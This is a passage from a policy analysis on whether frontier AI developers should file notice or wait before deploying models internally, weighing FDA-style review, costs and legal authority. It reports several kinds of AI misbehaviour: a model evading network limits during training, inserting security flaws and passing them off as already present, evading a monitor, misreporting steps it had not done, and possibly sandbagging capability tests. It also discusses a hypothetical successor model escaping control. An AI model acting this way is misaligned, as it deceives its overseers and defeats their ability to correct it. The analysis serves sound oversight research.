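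If private evaluators took over some of the work, the group would have developers pay the evaluators' fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an evaluator's income could come from one developer, and require evaluators to rotate. These rules address the old objection to private review boards for drugs.

#### Lies and honest mistakes

Charnock and colleagues seem optimistic in thinking that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators could later compare a false report with the facts. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with FDA, since most of its future profit depends on getting new drugs approved. A regulator that only received notices from AI developers would have no approval to withhold. The AI Now Institute observes that large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary cost, so fines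 may not make up for this.

Employees can expose a lie that an official would miss. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers, and *The Great American AI Act discussion draft*, a House proposal from June 2026, has a section against retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation would penalise developers that knowingly make false statements or fail to keep the required records, but protect those that correct their own errors in good faith. It would not penalise a developer merely for a truthful disclosure, because a company that expected punishment for admitting that 7 of 200 harmful changes got past its safeguards would have a reason not to run the test.

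Penalties and whistleblowers do little about honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's belief that Claude had no internet access in its tests. On a useful form, the developer would therefore state who checked each claim on which safety depends, and how. In the example, the entry about the outside firm's five days of attempts is more useful to an official than the statement that the agent cannot reach the internet. Those attempts would still not rule out an unknown flaw of the kind that OpenAI's agents found.

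## Whether developers should have to wait before internal use

A waiting period gives an official guaranteed time to object before a model starts work, but the delay means that it needs a stronger case than notice does. The case has four premises:

1. An AI model can seriously harm people outside the company before its release.
2. Some of that harm is impossible to undo.
3. A competent reviewer could see the danger, or a missing safeguard, in a filing.
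4. The delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

A wait makes sense only if all four conditions are true. For example, if a company could always repair the damage, prompt notice and a quick response would be enough.

### Harm before release

The break-ins of 2026 show that models can reach outsiders before release, and training records give some idea of how often they try. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model occasionally got around network restrictions during training and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task. It tried in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At that success rate, a million episodes would include about 100 unauthorised connections. Anthropic says that in every case it observed, the model used the access only to complete the task.

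An opponent of a wait can argue that the damage so far has been small, and that making every developer wait is a heavy response to stolen passwords and a crashed software store. Baker Botts points out that the incidents leading laboratories have disclosed include no widespread deaths and no losses above $1 billion.

How much damage an escaped model could do depends on its capabilities, which have changed quickly. Mythos Preview, which staff used for weeks before its announcement, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Serious harm before release is therefore possible, though nobody knows how likely. A wait that began only with internal deployment would not cover the connections the model made in training.

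### Harm that nobody can undo

Internal use looks like the easiest kind of deployment to reverse. A developer can end all its staff's access to a model at once, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but it cannot recall weights that outsiders have downloaded. Companies also keep old versions of their code, so they can remove a bad change once they find it.

But switching off a model does not bring back stolen weights or a leaked secret. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures, describes a harder case, in which a company uses a model to automate its research and the model helps determine the goals of its successor. If the first model is misaligned, a safety review before the successor's release may come too late, because the successor might be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop its release, or escape. The company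 would also be under pressure to release the successor because it is useful.

Nobody has observed this, but there is weak evidence that a model can corrupt the work it does for its developer. When Anthropic staff asked early versions of Mythos Preview to find security flaws, the models occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as already there. This happened only in a closed environment, and Anthropic never saw the model try it in real software.

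Some harm from internal use is irreversible, but most ordinary uses carry little risk of it. That risk best supports a wait before a company gives a model particular permissions, such as access to the internet, stored weights or the training of its successor. It gives little reason to delay ordinary uses, such as helping an engineer with a spreadsheet.

### What a reviewer could find in time

Anthropic has already tried a short wait before internal use. Its staff could previously use a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, the company kept the first usable version out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen sets of checks. The group replayed a week of real staff requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's cryptographic keys. The group also tested a version that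 researchers had altered to be less aware of being tested.

The model refused to steal anything. But it was better than its predecessor at doing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. The group found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the findings before they lifted the block.

Anthropic later admitted that the most worrying behaviours it saw in this model "were not caught by this window". They appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. Some were so rare that testers would have needed many more transcripts to see them, and the automated tester had trouble simulating very long work sessions. A small group also couldn't reproduce the variety of work a whole company gives a model.

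This is the best evidence against the third premise. The reviewers had the model and help from people who had built it, whereas an official reading a filing would have much less. A 30-day wait would allow more tests, but it would not reproduce the variety of ordinary use, and it could even delay the discovery of faults. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Internal use revealed problems while the company could still improve the model.

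A reviewer can be useful without predicting a model's behaviour, though. When FDA objected to trial plans in 2013, it mostly cited missing safeguards. An official who read Anthropic's findings could have asked whether the company should improve its monitor before using a model that was better at evading it. Anthropic also found that, in fewer than 0.0002% of the outputs it monitored, the model showed staff confidential information by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. The company then added safeguards. A reviewer could have foreseen this problem from a list of the agent's permissions, by asking whether they let it publish anything outside the company.

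The third premise therefore holds for missing controls but mostly fails for rare behaviour. This supports a short review of the safeguards, followed by limited, monitored use.

### What 30 days would cost

How long 30 days is depends on what one compares it with.

| Comparison | Length | What 30 days amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Mythos Preview before its announcement | 6 weeks | 71% of the period |
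| Median lead at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks | 7 weeks | 61% of the lead |
| Time an AI model stays current, according to *Out of Control* | 10–15 months | 7–10% of the model's life |
| Doubling of the length of task that models can complete | About 4 months | Growth by a factor of about 1.2 |

If Anthropic had filed on 24 February, when its staff got Mythos Preview, and then waited 30 days, staff could have started using the model on 26 March. Unless the company had postponed the announcement, that would have left 12 days of internal use before it.

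The last row uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. Over 30 days, that trend multiplies the horizon by 2^(30/120), or 1.19, so a horizon of 10 hours would become about 12. This factor shows how far the best models elsewhere might advance during the wait, not how much the waiting model would improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, the range the newest models have reached, so the factor extrapolates from an earlier trend.

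During a 30-day wait, a developer's staff can go on using the previous model, so the developer loses only the extra progress the new model would have brought. That is about three days' work if the new model would speed up research by 10%, and a full month's work at the old pace if it would double the speed. The wait therefore sets developers back most when a model would greatly accelerate AI research, and safety researchers worry most about the internal use of those same models.

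#### When a wait pays for itself

A wait is worth adding to notice if *p × H* is greater than *c × d*, where *p* is the extra chance that the wait prevents a serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *c* is the cost of each day's delay, and *d* is the number of days. There is no public figure for the daily cost, so suppose it is $5 million. A 30-day wait would then cost $150 million. To justify that, it would have to prevent a $1 billion harm in about one filing in seven. If the harm would cost $100 billion, preventing it once in about 670 filings would be enough. A one-day wait would cost $5 million and would be justified if it prevented a $1 billion harm once in 200 filings.

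These figures are invented, but they show where people disagree. Someone who expects harms on the scale seen so far will find 30 days far too long, while someone who takes catastrophe seriously may think the wait well worth it. A short wait is much easier to justify on either view, provided that reviewers make most of their findings in the first few days.

#### The FDA's "invisible graveyard"

Critics of an FDA for AI think regulators systematically undercount the harm from delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when a drug hurts someone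 but not when patients die waiting for one, and the article calls those patients the "invisible graveyard".

This argument is about approval before sale, where the public goes without the product until it is approved. A month's wait before internal use delays public access to a model only if it also delays the release. The point about incentives still applies, because an official who fears blame may order a hold to be safe. The article's objection that paperwork favours large companies has less force here if the rule covers only the few companies that can afford to train frontier models.

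### Competitors at home and abroad

If all American developers have to wait, none gains much on the others. Foreign developers would not have to wait, so they could gain on American ones. By the arithmetic above, an American company would often lose a few days of its lead. It would lose the full 30 days, a large part of a seven-week lead, only if it stopped working during the wait. The loss could become serious once models do most of the research.

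A rule on internal use would be harder to apply abroad than a rule on release. Hassabis says in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that his proposed tests could apply to the most capable models from any country. This is feasible because foreign companies want access to American customers. But the United States has no similar leverage over a Chinese developer that uses a model in its own offices. An American company might also give a new model to its staff abroad first, unless the law covered them too.

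An international agreement on waiting is difficult because outsiders cannot easily tell when a company's staff started using a model. Competition is therefore a good reason to keep the wait short. It is a weaker reason to object to confidential notice, which does not delay anyone.

### Delaying only the release

The best-known proposals from company leaders would not make developers wait before internal use. Hassabis's review of up to 30 days, voluntary at first and later compulsory for the American market, would happen before release. He would also encourage companies to vet key staff and secure their internal systems, and his standards body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. But he does not propose a check before a company's own staff start using a particular model.

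In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a law requiring a qualified third party to test each model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The last two can cause harm while a model is still inside the company, but the power he describes is to block its release.

Anthropic's accompanying framework goes a little further. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers (Anthropic, 2026). In extreme cases, an agency could seek restrictions on already deployed models. The framework elsewhere refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", so the agency could argue that this power covers in-house use. Even then, the framework has no waiting period, and staff could use a model for months before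 a report mentioned it. OpenAI's rival proposal is weaker on this point. Its evaluator could not block deployment at all, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

AI Futures Notes argues that delaying release alone may do harm, because it widens the gap between the models companies use and those everyone else can see. Suppose staff use a model for 42 days before release and a new law then adds a 30-day review. The gap grows to 72 days, during which the company can use the model to build a better one. Meanwhile, outside safety researchers cannot study the model, and the public has less time to understand what is coming. A 30-day wait before internal use would shrink the gap to 12 days if the release date stayed the same, or leave it at 42 days if the release also moved back by 30 days.

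The essay calls its view tentative and takes several objections seriously. Earlier release could help people use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also gives competitors a better tool for their own AI research, which the essay says may be the biggest drawback. Delaying release may also be a first political step towards delaying internal use.

For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, AI Futures would reverse the usual order and have companies release a model publicly before using it for that research. This would close the gap, but it would be dangerous with a model that can break into major operating systems. According to the essay, the catastrophic risk from current models of that kind is quite low, but its argument about the gap doesn't depend on that judgement. Any legislature that adds a review before release should at least ask what the company will do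 with the model in the meantime.

### Four designs on one timeline

In this example, the developer of the invented coding agent from the filing discussed earlier makes four significant changes in 2027 and files on the day each one is ready. The table below shows the first day staff may use each change under four possible rules.

| Ready | Change | Notice only | Notice and a 7-day wait | One 30-day wait per model family, then amendments | 30-day wait only above a capability threshold |
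|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Version 7.2 gets write access to training code | 1 March | 8 March | 31 March | 1 March |
| 20 April | Version 7.3, a much better programmer, replaces it | 20 April | 27 April | 20 April | 20 April |
| 10 May | Version 7.3 gets internet access | 10 May | 17 May | 10 May | 10 May |
| 1 August | Version 8, from a new training run, crosses the threshold | 1 August | 8 August | 31 August | 31 August |
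| | **Total delay** | **None** | **28 days** | **60 days** | **30 days** |

Under *notice only*, the developer tells the regulator what is happening, which adds almost no burden beyond the paperwork. But if the file shows that a safeguard is missing, the agent may already be editing training code by the time an official notices.

Requiring one wait per *model family* would follow the IND, whose later amendments need no new wait. The regulator would have a month to read about version 7.2 but no guaranteed time before version 7.3 goes online, even though going online is the change most likely to expose outsiders to risk. The developer would also have a reason to call version 8 "version 7.9" to avoid another wait, and a new model family is harder to recognise than a new drug molecule.

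Under a *capability threshold*, most models face no delay. But somebody has to test whether a model is above the threshold, and a model may perform below its ability on the test. The rule also doesn't account for permissions. In the example, version 7.3 goes online without a wait because it falls just short of the threshold.

The *short wait* gives the regulator some time before every change, including internet access, and causes less than half as much delay as the IND-style rule. Seven days would be too short for new experiments, but long enough to see that a filing lacks a stopping rule or that nobody has tested the agent's isolation. It is the best of the four options on this timeline. It would cause even less delay if it applied only to new permissions and major new models, with notice for everything else. The choice of seven days is arbitrary, and Anthropic's experience suggests that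 even one day can be useful.

A full 30-day wait for each change would add up to 120 days. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, shows how such a rule might work at release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day evaluation by the National Security Agency before initial release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would need another review before deploying a substantially modified model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

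#### Who would read the filings

The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on how often developers have to file. Suppose six developers each file four times a year, and each filing takes three specialists one week to review. That makes 72 weeks of work, which two full-time specialists could manage. If each developer filed almost weekly because it kept updating its models, the total might reach 300 filings and 900 weeks of work, which would require about 20 specialists. The government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that the developers want to hire.

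Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the government to struggle more with the volume of work than with a lack of competence. It suggests hiring through a national laboratory that can offer special pay. Josh Gottheimer, one of the House bill's sponsors, said in November that private testing organisations could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

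Permanent inspectors could shorten some reviews, because an inspector who already knew a company's systems would need less time to judge a small change than someone starting with a new file. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Inspectors might grow too close to the company they oversee, though rotating them would help.

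### What officials could hold a model for

A wait has little effect unless somebody can extend it when the filing reveals a problem. That power can be abused, as events in mid-2026 showed. In July the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the government's handling of Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 under a testing scheme that was supposed to be voluntary. After Anthropic decided to widen access to Fable and Mythos, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this too complex to enforce, shut the models down, and had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions lifted.

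Cato objects that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It says the government relied on verbal evidence about Fable and produced no expert evaluation. It fears that officials could use such powers to punish companies they dislike, especially because AI models produce speech. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval, but it accepts that a formal process would at least offer technical grounds, public reasons and a chance to appeal. It wants Congress to write the limits into law. Its criticism is therefore a strong argument against informal holds, but a weaker one against a narrow statutory power.

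Existing drafts differ widely on the grounds. Anthropic's framework lists four: a missing report or evaluation, an evaluator who was not independent or qualified, an evaluator without enough time or access, and a finding of significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards. One of its options would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic's later draft bill looks narrower. As Baker Botts describe it, the government could block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

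That test would make a waiting period nearly useless. An official who found on the sixth day that a filing said nothing about internet access could not show a risk of 50 deaths from a blank space. A law on internal use would need a ground like FDA's for incomplete filings, and the whole list could be short:

- The filing omits required information or contains a material error.
- Nobody has checked a claim on which safety depends, such as the claim that an agent is offline.
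- The company has no adequate way to monitor the agent or stop it.
- Tests or earlier incidents point to a specific serious harm that the safeguards don't address.

The law should also prohibit holds on grounds such as the political content of a model's answers or a general feeling that the model is too powerful. Officials would have to give written reasons within days and name the correction that would end the hold. A company that made the correction could then begin internal use, and a court could check whether the agency had treated the company's competitors the same way.

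Emergencies need a faster procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let named senior officials halt development, internal deployment or release immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That standard suits an AI agent that is attacking someone, but it is as unhelpful as Anthropic's standard when a developer submits a defective filing before first use.

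### Legal authority over in-house use

FDA's power over drug trials rests on a federal ban, and no similar ban covers a model that a developer runs on its own servers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) found it unclear what authority would let the president force developers to submit models for vetting before release. Requiring them to wait before using their own software would be at least as hard to justify under existing law.

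Export controls come closest to making developers wait before internal use. The order on Fable barred foreign nationals from accessing the model wherever they lived, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. AI Futures Notes says that the order may have delayed internal deployment as well as public access. But such an order would be a poor substitute for a safety rule, because it restricts employees by citizenship and does nothing about an agent that a citizen has connected to the internet.

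Congress could probably create the power under its authority over interstate commerce, if the statute explicitly named internal use. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a federal limit on growing wheat, even though the farmer had grown the extra wheat for use on his own farm. Training and running frontier models affects national markets far more directly than growing wheat for use on a farm.

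Free speech is a less settled problem. *Out of Control* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech resembles an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. That argument is strongest against a hold on a public chatbot. A rule that delays an agent's write access to training code still lets the company publish what it likes, although a developer could reply that code and research are speech too. No court has ruled on a hold of this kind.

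Current bills mostly do not require developers to wait before internal use. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If the federal power covered only release, the override could remove state rules on internal use without replacing them. Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying reports by Reuters and Politico, adds that under the draft no agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own authority. Such a clause might still allow an automatic wait after filing, because the statute would impose it, but an agency would need a judge to order a hold.

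In November the law firm Crowell & Moring expected both parties to support bills on frontier model safety. Its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still called the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Democrats would control Congress but not the White House. Until a law passes, developers will decide whether to wait before internal use. Anthropic says it will repeat its 24-hour check for future models. It could also invite the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to take part under existing voluntary arrangements.
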